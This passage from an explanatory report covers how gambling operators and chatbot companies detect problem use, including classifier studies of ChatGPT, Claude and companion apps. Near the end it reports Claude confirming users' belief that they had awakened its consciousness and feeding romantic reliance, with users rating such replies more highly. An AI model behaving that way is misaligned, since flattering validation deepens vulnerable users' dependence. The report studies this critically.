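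A learning algorithm then searches for combinations of features associated with the label. One popular algorithm, the random forest, builds many decision trees and combines their results. Each tree sorts customers by a series of questions about their features. Researchers often train the model on 80% of the customers and test it on the other 20%, because a model can fit quirks of the customers it was trained on that others don't share.

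The trained model gives each customer a score. To set the threshold for a flag, Perrot and colleagues chose the score with the highest Youden's index:

Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 0 for flagging at random and 1 for a perfect detector. It does not depend on how rare the problem is, so the threshold with the highest index can still produce far more false flags than true ones.

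Researchers usually compare models by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen problem gambler gets a higher score than a randomly chosen customer without a gambling problem. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

### The diagnostic criteria in account data

Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, tried to express each of the manual's nine criteria for gambling disorder as something an operator can count. A diagnosis requires four of the nine. They had the first three months of records for 982 British customers who had played on the gambling site Unibet for at least three weeks. Catania worked for Kindred, which supplied the data.

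| Criterion | Measure in the account | Result among 982 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Hours, active days, daily deposits, contacts with customer service | On average 126 hours and 50 active days in three months |
| Tolerance | Growth in active days and in deposits | 82% went from one active day in the first week to six in the last |
| Withdrawal | Abusive messages to customer service | 11 customers |
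| Loss of control | Removing a limit they had set themselves; cancelling a withdrawal of money | 9 removed a limit or similar tool at least twice; 39 cancelled withdrawals |
| Gambling when distressed | None, unless the customer mentions it | No cases |
| Chasing losses | Largest deposit compared with the first | Threefold increase on average; none for almost 30% |
| Lying about gambling | Statements to staff that the account contradicts | No cases |
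| Risking a relationship, job or education | Someone else asks the company to close the account | A handful of customers |
| Relying on others for money | Number of credit cards; repeated requests for free bets | 12 customers asked for a bonus more than ten times |

Two criteria, gambling when distressed and lying, had no measures. Several others had measures that are easy to count but only loosely related to the symptom. A customer may insult staff because a payment is late, or register a second credit card without ever asking family for rent money. The tolerance measure flagged more than four-fifths of the sample. The sample consisted of new customers who had stayed for at least three weeks, so most of them were bound to be gambling more than in their first week.

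The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups similar customers without any prior labels. It put 646 customers in a group they named non-problem gamblers and 324 in a group they named at-risk gamblers. Nine others formed a group that stood out for abusive messages and requests for bonuses, and three formed a group with enormous deposits. Catania and Griffiths suggest that these 12 people, 1.2% of the sample, may be the problem gamblers, because a national survey had found a similar rate of 0.9%. But that survey covered the whole British population, most of whom were not regular customers of a gambling site. None of the 982 customers had filled in a questionnaire, so nobody knows which of them had a gambling disorder.

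### Predicting what gamblers report about themselves

Studies that link gambling accounts to answers on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) can check their flags against what players report about themselves. In 2022, Auer and Griffiths studied the records of casino customers who had volunteered to take the questionnaire on the operator's website. Of the 1,287 respondents, 60 gave the most extreme answer to all nine questions, while only eight scored one point less. The researchers suspected that some people had clicked through without reading, so they removed everyone who had answered too quickly. Of the remaining 945, 248 (26%) were problem gamblers according to their answers. A random forest trained on account data from the 30 days before the questionnaire reached an AUC of 0.73. The features it relied on most included age, amounts deposited and bet, losses per day and per session,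 deposits per session, how often players nearly emptied their accounts, and breaks from play.

The problem gamblers gambled less in total than the others. Over the month, they bet €3,253 on average and played on 5.8 days, while the others bet €7,032 and played on 8.3 days. A detector that looked for the heaviest customers would therefore have missed many people who were struggling. The problem gamblers stood out by how they played. They deposited money more often within a session and lost about €68 per gambling day, whereas the others came out roughly €4 ahead. Auer and Griffiths think the lower totals reflect attempts to stop, since 46% of the problem gamblers had taken a break from play during the month, against 12% of the others. So the model learned partly to recognise customers who had already noticed a problem and done something about it.

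The gambling industry's own rules tend to pick out the heaviest customers. Five large British operators helped develop nine "markers of harm", such as late-night gambling and failed deposits, each scored from 0 to 3. In a study of sports bettors that Auer and Griffiths describe, high scores were strongly associated with being among the top 1% or 6% of customers by number of bets or money wagered. On an average day, fewer than 1% of players scored high enough to trigger any intervention.

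Perrot and colleagues had unusually complete data because the French regulator could combine each person's account records from all licensed sports betting, horse-race betting and poker operators. The regulator emailed 840,797 gamblers, and 9,306 (1.1%) completed the survey. The researchers used four months of records to predict each person's PGSI score for the past 30 days. On a test sample of 1,472 people, the model reached an AUC of 0.82. It flagged 83 of the 110 problem gamblers and 300 other people, so 22% of those it flagged were problem gamblers.

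Of the 300 people falsely flagged, 56 were at moderate risk by their own answers, 152 were at low risk, and 92 reported no symptoms. An operator that sends a gentle message might not mind reaching someone at moderate risk, but one that closes accounts should be concerned about the 92 with no reported symptoms. The same method did much worse on lottery players, among whom problem gambling was far rarer, and only 6 of its 96 flags were correct.

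The records were also incomplete, which limited what the model could detect. Some people gambled mainly in shops or at racecourses, some blamed their problems on a kind of gambling that the data left out, and others had problems earlier in the year but not in the past month. When the researchers excluded these people, the share of problem gamblers that the model identified rose from 75% to 85%.

The highest AUC among these studies, 0.84, comes from a 2023 model by Murch and colleagues, who linked PGSI answers from 9,145 users of Quebec's provincial gambling site to a year of records. Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, suspect that inactive customers made the task easier. A single bet in the previous year was enough to get into the sample, so the model could do well partly by separating people who still gambled from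 people who hardly did. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, warn more generally that a model that doesn't account for how engaged people are may do little more than tell regular players from occasional ones. The Quebec system does seem to have kept working, however. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* describes a second survey of 11,258 users in 2022 and concludes that such systems can be stable in practice.

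In Auer and Griffiths's 2026 study, a model with a respectable AUC was wrong about most of the customers it flagged. After excluding customers who only played lotteries, they had 963 users of a North American gambling site, 17% of them problem gamblers. Their best model had an AUC of 0.79. At the threshold they used, it found 52% of the problem gamblers, but only 23% of the customers it flagged were problem gamblers, compared with about 17% if customers had been flagged at random. Another model was 83% accurate but found only 3% of the problem gamblers. Ghaharian and colleagues cite commercial systems advertised as more than 80%, 87% and more than 90% accurate, and note that these figures are nearly impossible to evaluate without knowing how common the problem was in the sample and how the company defined it.

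Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of 36 imaginary detectors and asked whether each was good enough for real use. The detectors they were likely to approve had an average sensitivity of about 74% and specificity of about 69%. Most published systems fell short of that when their developers first tested them. The French model for sports betting, racing and poker exceeds both averages, with 76% and 78%. But by design, the charts did not show how common gambling problems are, so participants could not have worked out what share of flags would be wrong. They might have been less willing to approve a detector if they had known that almost four in five of its flags were mistaken.

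### Self-exclusion as a label

Questionnaires are expensive and few customers answer them, so many researchers have instead trained models to predict voluntary self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the operator to block them from gambling for a set period. Operators already record which customers self-exclude and when, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say about themselves.

But people who ask to be blocked don't necessarily have a disorder. Some self-exclude because they are annoyed with the company, want to close an account, or want to prevent a future problem. In a study of 7,732 self-excluders by Catania and Griffiths, described in Auer and Griffiths's 2026 paper, half of those who chose a six-month exclusion had registered less than a week earlier, and almost a fifth had been active for less than 24 hours. It would be hard to become addicted to a website in that time,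 although some may already have become addicted on another site.

The two labels matched poorly in the French data. In the test sample, 42 of the 110 problem gamblers had temporarily self-excluded at some point in their lives, but so had 104 people who were not problem gamblers, including 26 with no symptoms. Using self-exclusion as the label would have missed 62% of the problem gamblers, and 71% of the people it marked as cases would not have been problem gamblers by their own answers. This comparison makes self-exclusion look a little worse than it is as a label, because it counts exclusions over a lifetime, while the PGSI scores covered only the past month. Some of the 104 may have been problem gamblers who had recovered, possibly with the help of the exclusion.

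A model trained to predict self-exclusion also learns what leads people to use protective tools, which isn't necessarily what harms them. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, a study across several operators and countries, found that future self-exclusion was associated with frequent use of limits, earlier self-exclusions, frequent deposits within a session and playing many types of game. Customers who never set a limit because they don't think they have a problem would score lower on the measures of protective tool use, however much trouble they were in.

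Account deletions and cancelled subscriptions would be even harder to interpret as signs of dependence on a chatbot than self-exclusion is as a sign of gambling addiction. Self-exclusion is at least a tool for controlling gambling, whereas people leave chatbots for many ordinary reasons. A chatbot company could use its records of deletions and cancellations to predict who will leave, but it shouldn't call the result a prediction of dependence.

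### Hours on a phone

Phones offer a test of the simplest marker, the amount of time a person spends. Researchers asked people to estimate their screen time for years before phones began to log it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) combined studies that measured use both ways. People's estimates were rarely accurate and correlated only moderately with the logs, at about 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

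Questionnaires about problematic use agreed with the logs even less, with a correlation of about 0.25. Logged use can therefore statistically account for only about 6% of the variation in questionnaire scores (0.25 squared). If hours and scores both followed a bell curve, and a company flagged the tenth of its users who spent the most time, about 19% of the people flagged would also be in the top tenth for problematic use, compared with 10% if it picked users at random. A detector based on hours alone would do better than chance, but it would be wrong about most of the people it flagged and would miss most of those with the highest scores.

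The weak correlation doesn't prove that long hours of phone use are harmless. Questionnaires cover feelings and consequences that logs don't record, and people may misjudge those as badly as they misjudge their screen time. Total screen time also combines different activities, such as following a map, talking to a grandchild and scrolling at 2 a.m. Logs record time more reliably than self-reports do, but a detector of dependence is meant to measure something other than time.

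If people who feel bad about their phone use also overestimate their hours, a survey will overstate the link between use and problems. Surveys that ask chatbot users how long they spend on it can have the same error, which the company's logs would correct. But logged hours would not be enough to tell whether a user had a problem, because the person in most trouble may be trying hard to limit their use, like the casino customers who bet less because they kept taking breaks.

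### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot company could build a detector in the same way, with features from its records, a label, a model and a threshold. The gambling studies suggest trying measures of what happens within a session and of how people return after stopping, which did better than totals. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, found that 30 days of account data worked about as well as six months in a sample of 1,470 Australian customers, so a detector might not need a very long history. That result may not transfer to chatbots, because serious gambling losses can accumulate within a month, while a friendship that somebody neglects for a chatbot might take a year to fade.

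The largest difference between gambling records and chatbot records is that a gambling company knows exactly how much money each customer has lost, and losing money is one of the main ways gambling hurts people. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot spends the same whether they write twice a week or all night, and the chatbot company has no running total of the sleep they lose or the lectures they miss.

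Even losses are hard to interpret, because operators seldom know a customer's income or debts. Ghaharian and colleagues note that a loss one customer can easily afford might leave another unable to pay the rent. Britain's gambling regulator has found high-risk players at every level of stakes. Auer and Griffiths's 2026 study gives some reason to think detectors could work without financial data, since adding the amounts that people bet, deposited and lost did not improve a model that already had behavioural features. But those features included how often people deposited money, which has no counterpart in a chatbot's records. The larger model also fitted worse than the smaller one contained within it, which shouldn't happen if both were fitted and compared on the same data.

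Chatbot companies have their users' own words, which gambling companies mostly lack. Two-thirds of the 982 customers in Catania and Griffiths's sample never contacted customer service, and those who did were presumably writing about payments and bonuses. None mentioned gambling to escape a bad mood, though some very likely gambled for that reason.

Work by Heirene and colleagues suggests that asking people even a few questions can improve detection from behaviour. With account data alone, their model had an AUC of about 0.75. Adding customers' answers to two survey questions, on how many gambling accounts they held and how satisfied they were with their gambling, raised the AUC to 0.85. Almost all of the gain came from the question about satisfaction. Even so, only 33% to 50% of the customers flagged as high-risk really were, according to the University of Sydney's summary of the research.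 The university advises operators to use the results to guide support, not to label people as problem gamblers.

Some of that gain probably arose because customers answered the satisfaction question in the same survey as the PGSI, so anyone feeling bad about their gambling that day would have answered both accordingly. They were also replying to a direct question, whereas a chatbot user may go for months without mentioning how they feel about their use, so a company that wants to know might have to ask.

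Users' remarks could also replace the most persuasive gambling markers, which show a customer reversing a stated intention. For example, a customer sets a deposit limit and later removes it, or asks to withdraw winnings and then cancels. These reversals are much more direct evidence of loss of control than a count of hours is. Chatbot records seldom contain such formal statements of intent, so a detector would have to rely on remarks like the one Ruth, the ambulance dispatcher, made about meaning to skip a day.

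## Reading dependence from a single conversation

Remarks like Ruth's are harder for a program to count than deposits, because people phrase the same thought in many ways, and the same words can be a confession, a joke or a line from a story. Researchers therefore use a separate classifier, usually a second language model, to interpret the remarks, and have mostly applied it to one conversation at a time.

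### How a language model becomes a classifier

The researcher starts with a written definition of one behaviour, often as a question such as "Does the user express a fear of addiction?" The definition may also give examples and describe similar behaviours that don't count. The researcher then adds the message to be judged, marks it, and includes some of the surrounding turns (a turn is one message from the user or the chatbot). The instructions end with the permitted answers, typically yes, no or unsure. Unlike the random forests used in gambling research, the model doesn't have to be trained on labelled cases first. Researchers call the method zero-shot prompting if the instructions contain only the definition, and few-shot prompting if they also contain a few sample messages with the correct answers.

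The surrounding turns can change the answer. Suppose the question is whether the user presents the chatbot as irreplaceable compared with people, and the marked message is Ruth's "You're the only one I can talk to at this hour." Given only this message, a model might output "yes." If Ruth had just mentioned that her friends were all asleep, "no" would be the better answer. But if she added three turns later that she had also stopped calling them during the day, the better answer would again be "yes."

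These answers are about individual messages, so judging a conversation or a user requires a rule for combining them. One simple rule counts a conversation as positive if any message in it is positive. A user's score can then be the share of their conversations that are positive. If Ruth had 20 conversations in a month and two were positive, her score would be 10%, whether each of those two contained one positive message or forty.

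### OpenAI's classifiers for ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used this method on more than 3 million conversations. Their EmoClassifiersV1 is a set of 25 classifiers for what they call affective cues, signs that emotion plays a meaningful part in an exchange. Five top-level classifiers check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. The other twenty check for more specific cues, twelve of them in the user's messages, such as seeking support or preferring the chatbot to people for emotional conversations. Six cover the chatbot's messages, for example calling the user "honey", and two cover a user's message together with the reply.

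Each finer classifier belongs to one or more of the five themes and runs only if the top-level classifier for at least one of those themes is positive. Otherwise the program records a "no" without checking. This saves a great deal of computing, because most ChatGPT conversations have little emotional content, but it also means that the finer classifiers can't catch anything the top level misses. The top-level classifier for dependence looks for reliance on the chatbot for emotional validation or support, so the conversations of a student who can no longer start an essay without ChatGPT would probably never reach the finer classifiers.

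The definitions are short, and some are very broad. The one for distress when the chatbot is unavailable includes frustration at delays, or at the chatbot "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose". A lawyer who swears at ChatGPT for ruining a table might meet that definition. The general instructions tell the model to ignore fiction that the user wants help writing, which partly solves the role-play problem. They also allow the model to answer no when a message is too short to judge. That is sensible, but it could exclude messages like "back again lol" that may be signs of dependence.

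The any-message rule creates a bias in long conversations, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10% in a conversation of 10 messages and 63% in one of 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they wrote the same kind of messages as everyone else.

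To correct for this, the researchers propose an adjusted score. If a conversation has N judged messages, m of them positive, and K is the length of a standard conversation, then for conversations of at least that length:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b messages from a. The score is the probability that a random sample of K messages includes at least one positive. With K = 10, a conversation with one positive message out of 100 scores 0.10 instead of 1, and one with five positives out of 100 scores 0.42. When Phang and colleagues applied the correction, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the pattern from light to heavy users stayed much the same.

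The correction can't distinguish a false positive from a rare but important remark. If Ruth wrote once in 100 messages that she had tried three times to stop and failed, that would also score 0.10. The researchers kept the uncorrected score for most of their results. In the large study of ordinary ChatGPT use, they also avoided part of the problem by having the model judge each conversation as a whole instead of adding up its answers for each message.

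Phang and colleagues found that a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the cues. They examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, who talked to it mainly in English. Most of these users rarely triggered most of the classifiers, for example in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the users who most often sought support weren't necessarily the ones the chatbot most often called "honey".

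Because of this concentration, a company would need to look closely at only a few users. But that group would include anyone who was talking through a divorce every evening, and most of those people may be coping well.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but report no error rates. They regard the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of conversation, not as precise descriptions of individual exchanges. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the top-level classifiers in a larger share of their conversations, as well as the finer classifiers for affection, attributing human qualities to the chatbot and seeking support.

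This is decent evidence that the classifiers detect something real about how people relate to ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that they detect dependence. None of the survey's 11 questions was about trouble stopping, lost sleep or neglected work. The closest were about whether users would be upset to lose access for a while, and whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people. The comparison is also between group averages, which can differ clearly even when a classifier is wrong about many individuals. In the accompanying 28-day trial, lonelier participants triggered the classifiers more often, but the researchers saw no similar pattern for those who began with higher scores for emotional dependence or problematic use.

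### Fourteen behaviours in companion conversations

Nguyen and colleagues first had people label the conversations, which let them measure a detector's mistakes. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, derived from 44 earlier papers, and 35 kinds of relational harm, derived from another 69. They applied it to 114 transcripts from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing pure storytelling.

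Five of the researchers labelled the transcripts. Three to five of them read each transcript independently and marked every turn that showed one of the behaviours. They then reviewed the combined labels and kept those that a majority supported. Before this review, they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The median for the 14 behaviours was 0.73, and 12 of them reached at least 0.60, which is reasonable agreement for such subtle material. However, the readers were co-authors who had practised with the same codebook, so clinicians or other outsiders might agree less.

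At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the 12,726 user turns. Both figures use the same labels, but the first is much higher because the any-message rule counts a whole transcript if even one turn is labelled. The typical transcript among the 72 had four labelled turns. As at OpenAI, a few people accounted for much of the total, with five transcripts containing 61% of all labelled turns.

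The most common behaviour was sharing one's private life. The researchers give the example of a user who says that their parents have been fighting and that it has been hard on them. The second most common was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Together these two made up 62% of all the labels, and both are ordinary things to do with a companion app, so the results do not show that 63.2% of these users were dependent. Nguyen and colleagues also say that no single behaviour establishes clinical dependence or harm.

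Signs of harm appeared in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. A bad outcome counted as relational harm only if the conversation connected it to the chatbot, so sadness about an unrelated illness would not qualify. Even so, 67 of the 117 harm labels were for negative emotions (anger, distress or sadness). One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and was furious when it replied by asking his name. His anger was justified, and it is little evidence of whether he was dependent.

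Functional impairment is closer to what a detector of dependence needs to find, but it hardly appeared. The readers found no confirmed cases of isolation, depression or physical problems such as insomnia that they could connect to the chatbot. Perhaps none of the users had been harmed in these ways, or perhaps they had no reason to tell the chatbot. Another 19 labels were for "dependency", which the taxonomy lists as a harm, while also listing emotional dependence as a behaviour. The researchers report that the two often occur together, but this is probably partly because their definitions overlap. One of their examples of dependency is a user thanking her companion for a talk that had made her feel better.

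### How well the detectors worked

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each of the 14 behaviours, but none for the harms. They used three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run on their own computers without sending intimate conversations to another company. Each prompt defined the behaviour, explained how it differs from similar ones, and gave rules for deciding. The model also received the marked message, with up to five messages before it and five after.

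The researchers varied the prompt as well as the model. They tried zero-shot prompting and two ways of choosing examples for few-shot prompting, each with and without the model's built-in reasoning mode. They also tested a majority vote of the three models, for a total of 24 configurations for each behaviour.

A configuration counted as satisfactory if it had an F1 score of at least 0.70 for the behaviour and a macro-F1 of at least 0.80. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the messages that show the behaviour and one for finding those that don't. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one configuration met both criteria.

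| Behaviour | Labelled turns | Transcripts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort or support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Distress when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
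| Catching emotions from it | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fear or grief about losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calling it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Having less need of other people | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

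In the test, the best detector of users letting the chatbot judge their feelings or decisions found 87% of the cases and made no false positives. This behaviour matters for dependence because users give up some of their own judgement, and it seems to leave fairly clear evidence in what they write.

The scores in the table are also inflated, because each one comes from the best of 24 configurations for that behaviour, and the researchers chose that configuration using the same messages they scored it on. For treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, only one of the 24 configurations reached 0.70. For depending on the chatbot for comfort, GLM with zero-shot prompting and no reasoning mode found only 15% of the cases, while Gemma found 74% under the same conditions. A company that used the taxonomy with a different model couldn't assume it would get the scores in the table.

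GLM's perfect score for feeling less alone is weak evidence that it can detect this behaviour. Recall was always 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests that the test set had only two positive examples, and Kimi found no cases in any of its six configurations. The scores for fear of losing the chatbot come from more messages, but only two people wrote them, so a detector could do well by recognising how those two express themselves.

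The researchers also built each test set with one positive message for every four negatives, so that they could compare rare and common behaviours fairly. They made the task harder by drawing half of the negatives from messages that showed some other behaviour on the list. But users depended on the chatbot for comfort in only 1.4% of their turns in the full set of transcripts, compared with 20% of messages in the test set, so a detector would have lower precision in actual use than in the test.

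### The behaviours that no detector found

The two failures are among the most relevant behaviours for detecting dependence. The taxonomy defines compulsive return as difficulty reducing, stopping or controlling use, together with repeated returns despite attempts to stop or awareness of bad consequences. Of the behaviours listed, this is the closest to the definition of unhealthy dependence. It occurred once in 12,726 user turns, and no configuration detected it.

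With a single case, recall can only be 0% or 100%, so this doesn't show that language models are incapable of recognising compulsive return. Few-shot prompting could hardly help either, because the researchers excluded the tested user's own messages from the examples and no other user had written a message describing compulsive return. It is more informative that the behaviour appeared so rarely. Whole forums on Reddit are filled with accounts of this problem, but only one message clearly described it in these private conversations, which came from users of companion chatbots, some with long histories.

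The definition is probably part of the reason. Ruth's "I told myself I'd skip today, and here I am" describes one failed intention, but the definition requires repeated returns, so a strict reader would rightly leave her message unlabelled. The human readers also found compulsive return hard to label, and their agreement on it was the lowest for any of the 14 behaviours, with an alpha of 0.53. Nguyen and colleagues list it among the behaviours that require evidence from several sessions, but the detectors had at most ten neighbouring messages.

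Claims of needing other people less were nearly as rare. They appeared once in each of five transcripts, and again no configuration found any. This failure is harder to excuse, because someone can say in one sentence that they no longer feel like talking to their friends. The sample is still tiny, and a detector that finds 40% of such claims on average would miss all five about 8% of the time. But it is striking that three models, with three kinds of prompt, all failed.

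One possible explanation is that the detectors confuse dependence with praise for the chatbot. They did very well on claims that the chatbot is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, with an F1 of up to 0.96. "Nobody gets me like you do" praises the chatbot, whereas "I don't really bother with my friends now" reports a change in the user's life. Detectors that mostly responded to praise would catch the first kind of sentence and miss the second, which is better evidence of harm.

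The failures barely affect the result of 12 out of 14, because each behaviour counts equally. Macro-F1 also understates how complete they are. A program that always answers no has a macro-F1 of 0.44 when there is one positive for every four negatives, and no configuration scored higher on these two behaviours.

A stronger language model might well recognise the claims about other people, but it wouldn't help much in detecting compulsive return if the evidence is in last month's conversations.

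### Rating degrees of reliance

Yes-or-no labels don't distinguish mild cases from extreme ones. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues used a four-level scale instead. For reliance, "none" means the AI is one resource among many and the person functions normally without it. "Mild" covers habitual checking or some discomfort without the AI. "Moderate" means the person has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable. "Severe" means the person cannot function without it, as in "I can't get through my day without you".

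Attachment has its own scale, so a detector can rate someone high on attachment and low on dependence, or the reverse. At the mild level, talking to the AI is a pleasant routine, and the person's self-worth remains independent of it. At the moderate level, the AI begins to replace relationships, and at the severe level, the person's identity is tied to the AI.

This scale comes much closer to measuring functional impairment than a list of emotional cues does. But a transcript may not show whether the user functions normally without Claude, so in practice the classifier has to treat a lack of complaints as a sign of normal functioning.

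Sharma and colleagues used two models. The smaller, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept about 7% of the 1.5 million. The larger, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated those that remained. The first step is a gate like OpenAI's, and here the researchers measured how many relevant conversations it missed. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the smaller model removed 9% of those that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe for reliance, attachment, vulnerability or treating the AI as an authority.

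To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, including reliance and attachment. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Reliance and attachment were among the scales with the highest exact agreement. However, the sample was small, and because only one person labelled it, nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

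The scale for treating the AI as an authority was meant to find users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for things. The classifier also mistakenly flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master", because it responded to the right words but got the relationship backwards.

The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about one in 390 of the sample. According to their summaries, nearly all involved intensive use of Claude for support, and compulsive use was also common. Users dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, called Claude the only one who understood them, and worried about message limits. In about a quarter of the conversations, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. Most users had some support but used Claude to fill the gaps in it.

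These conversations contain some of the evidence missing from the companion transcripts. In one group, people consulted Claude compulsively across 40 to more than 300 exchanges, asked whether to shower or eat first, and kept returning after saying they would act on their own. In another, people repeatedly asked for the same reassurance, even after promising to stop. So a single conversation can show a loss of control if it is long enough.

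The length of a conversation depends partly on the user's habits. Many chatbots keep a conversation open until the user starts a new one, so one conversation may contain many sessions. A classifier would have both of Ruth's remarks together if she used the same thread every morning, but only one at a time if she opened a new thread each day.

### Judging while replying

Detecting dependence is easier for a separate classifier than for a chatbot that must do it during the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues' detectors received up to five messages that came after the one they were judging, which a chatbot would not have when it replied. If Ruth explained in her next message that everyone else was asleep, only the classifier could take that into account. The published scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would do in the middle of a conversation.

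The chatbot also has to answer the user. When Ruth asks for help with a message to her sister, a good answer is that message. A classifier is prompted only to assess dependence, while a chatbot has to recognize without being asked that dependence is relevant.

Sharma and colleagues offer some evidence that chatbots can detect dependence from a single conversation. When users repeatedly asked for reassurance, Claude frequently described the pattern to them as reassurance-seeking or as resembling obsessive-compulsive disorder. Users often agreed and kept asking. These were ordinary conversations, so the researchers had not told Claude to look for dependence.

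That shows that a chatbot sometimes recognises compulsive behaviour as it happens, but not how often. The researchers found these conversations through a classifier that had rated them moderate or severe, so they don show how many users Claude wrongly described as compulsive when their behaviour was harmless. "Frequently" comes from a language model's summary of a group of conversations, not from a count, and the researchers noticed during development that such summaries sometimes misrepresented the transcripts. Repeated reassurance-seeking is also unusually easy to recognise, because the evidence is a series of nearly identical questions in the same conversation.

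In other conversations, Claude's own replies encouraged the dependence. Some users believed they had awakened its consciousness, and Claude frequently confirmed their special role. Other users asked for romantic messages at every step, and Claude kept writing them. A chatbot would have to recognise that its earlier replies were having this effect. A separate classifier can examine both sides of the conversation, and OpenAI's set includes some that check the chatbot's replies, such as one for clingy demands on the user.

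Training may not correct the problem by itself. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or took over their judgements and decisions. Training a chatbot mainly on such ratings could discourage replies that point out a worrying pattern. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

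Researchers could compare the two approaches by taking transcripts that people have already labelled, cutting each one off at the message in question, and having the chatbot write the next reply. Human readers would judge whether the reply showed any recognition of the behaviour. A separate classifier would get the same shortened transcripts. The test would also need many harmless conversations to measure false alarms, since a chatbot that asked every user about dependence would never miss a case.

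Such a test would still leave out the chatbot's ability to ask questions, because the transcript is fixed. When Ruth mentions that she meant to skip a day, the chatbot can ask whether she has tried to skip others. If she says this was her third attempt this month, the chatbot has evidence of repeated returns that her first message didn't provide.

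## Following a user across sessions

A company that had kept Ruth's earlier conversations could check, without asking her, for other failed attempts to skip a day. It could also compare her current use with her past use. Forty minutes every morning is hard to interpret by itself, but it would be more worrying if she had written for ten minutes a morning in January and had since started writing on her days off as well.

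Unhealthy dependence takes time to develop. People who have trouble regulating their use repeatedly use the chatbot more than they meant to, and the friendships or work they neglect usually suffer gradually. Each conversation along the way may still be helpful. In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, conversations generally improved people's mood in the short term, yet all three groups of psychologically vulnerable participants had declines in mood during the week. An observer who judged each conversation separately would have missed these declines. The companions may not have caused them, since people who are anxious or depressed have bad weeks anyway.

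Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no direct association with later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for use at follow-up. People who had kept up intensive use reported somewhat lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. The researchers argue that risks can emerge from a pattern of use even if no single exchange is harmful. But later use, time with other people and wellbeing were all measured in the same follow-up survey, so people may have kept using the chatbot because they were already unhappy.

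### What a history adds

Timestamps show how often someone uses a chatbot, whether that use is growing, and how long each session lasts. Milton and colleagues found the first two more informative than session length. They point out that current legislation on companion chatbots nevertheless focuses on long sessions.

These measures also change in ordinary use. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day trial of a companion agent in which participants held about four sessions a day throughout, but their messages became about 4% shorter each day. At that rate, messages on the last day would be a little over half as long as on the first. A program that treated every change as a warning sign would mostly flag people who were getting used to a product.

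The time of a session is most useful when compared with the user's own routine. Ruth normally writes at six in the morning. If she also began writing at two in the afternoon, when she used to be asleep, the company would have some evidence that she was losing sleep. But a change of shift would produce the same timestamps.

A history can also link what a user said they would do with what they did next. A program could search for statements such as "I'm taking a week off", save the date, and check when the next session began. It might find that a user had announced three such breaks and come back within two days each time. This works only if the record includes the gaps between sessions. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a proposal for studying emotional support over time, includes periods of non-use, returns and endings in its definition of a user's history.

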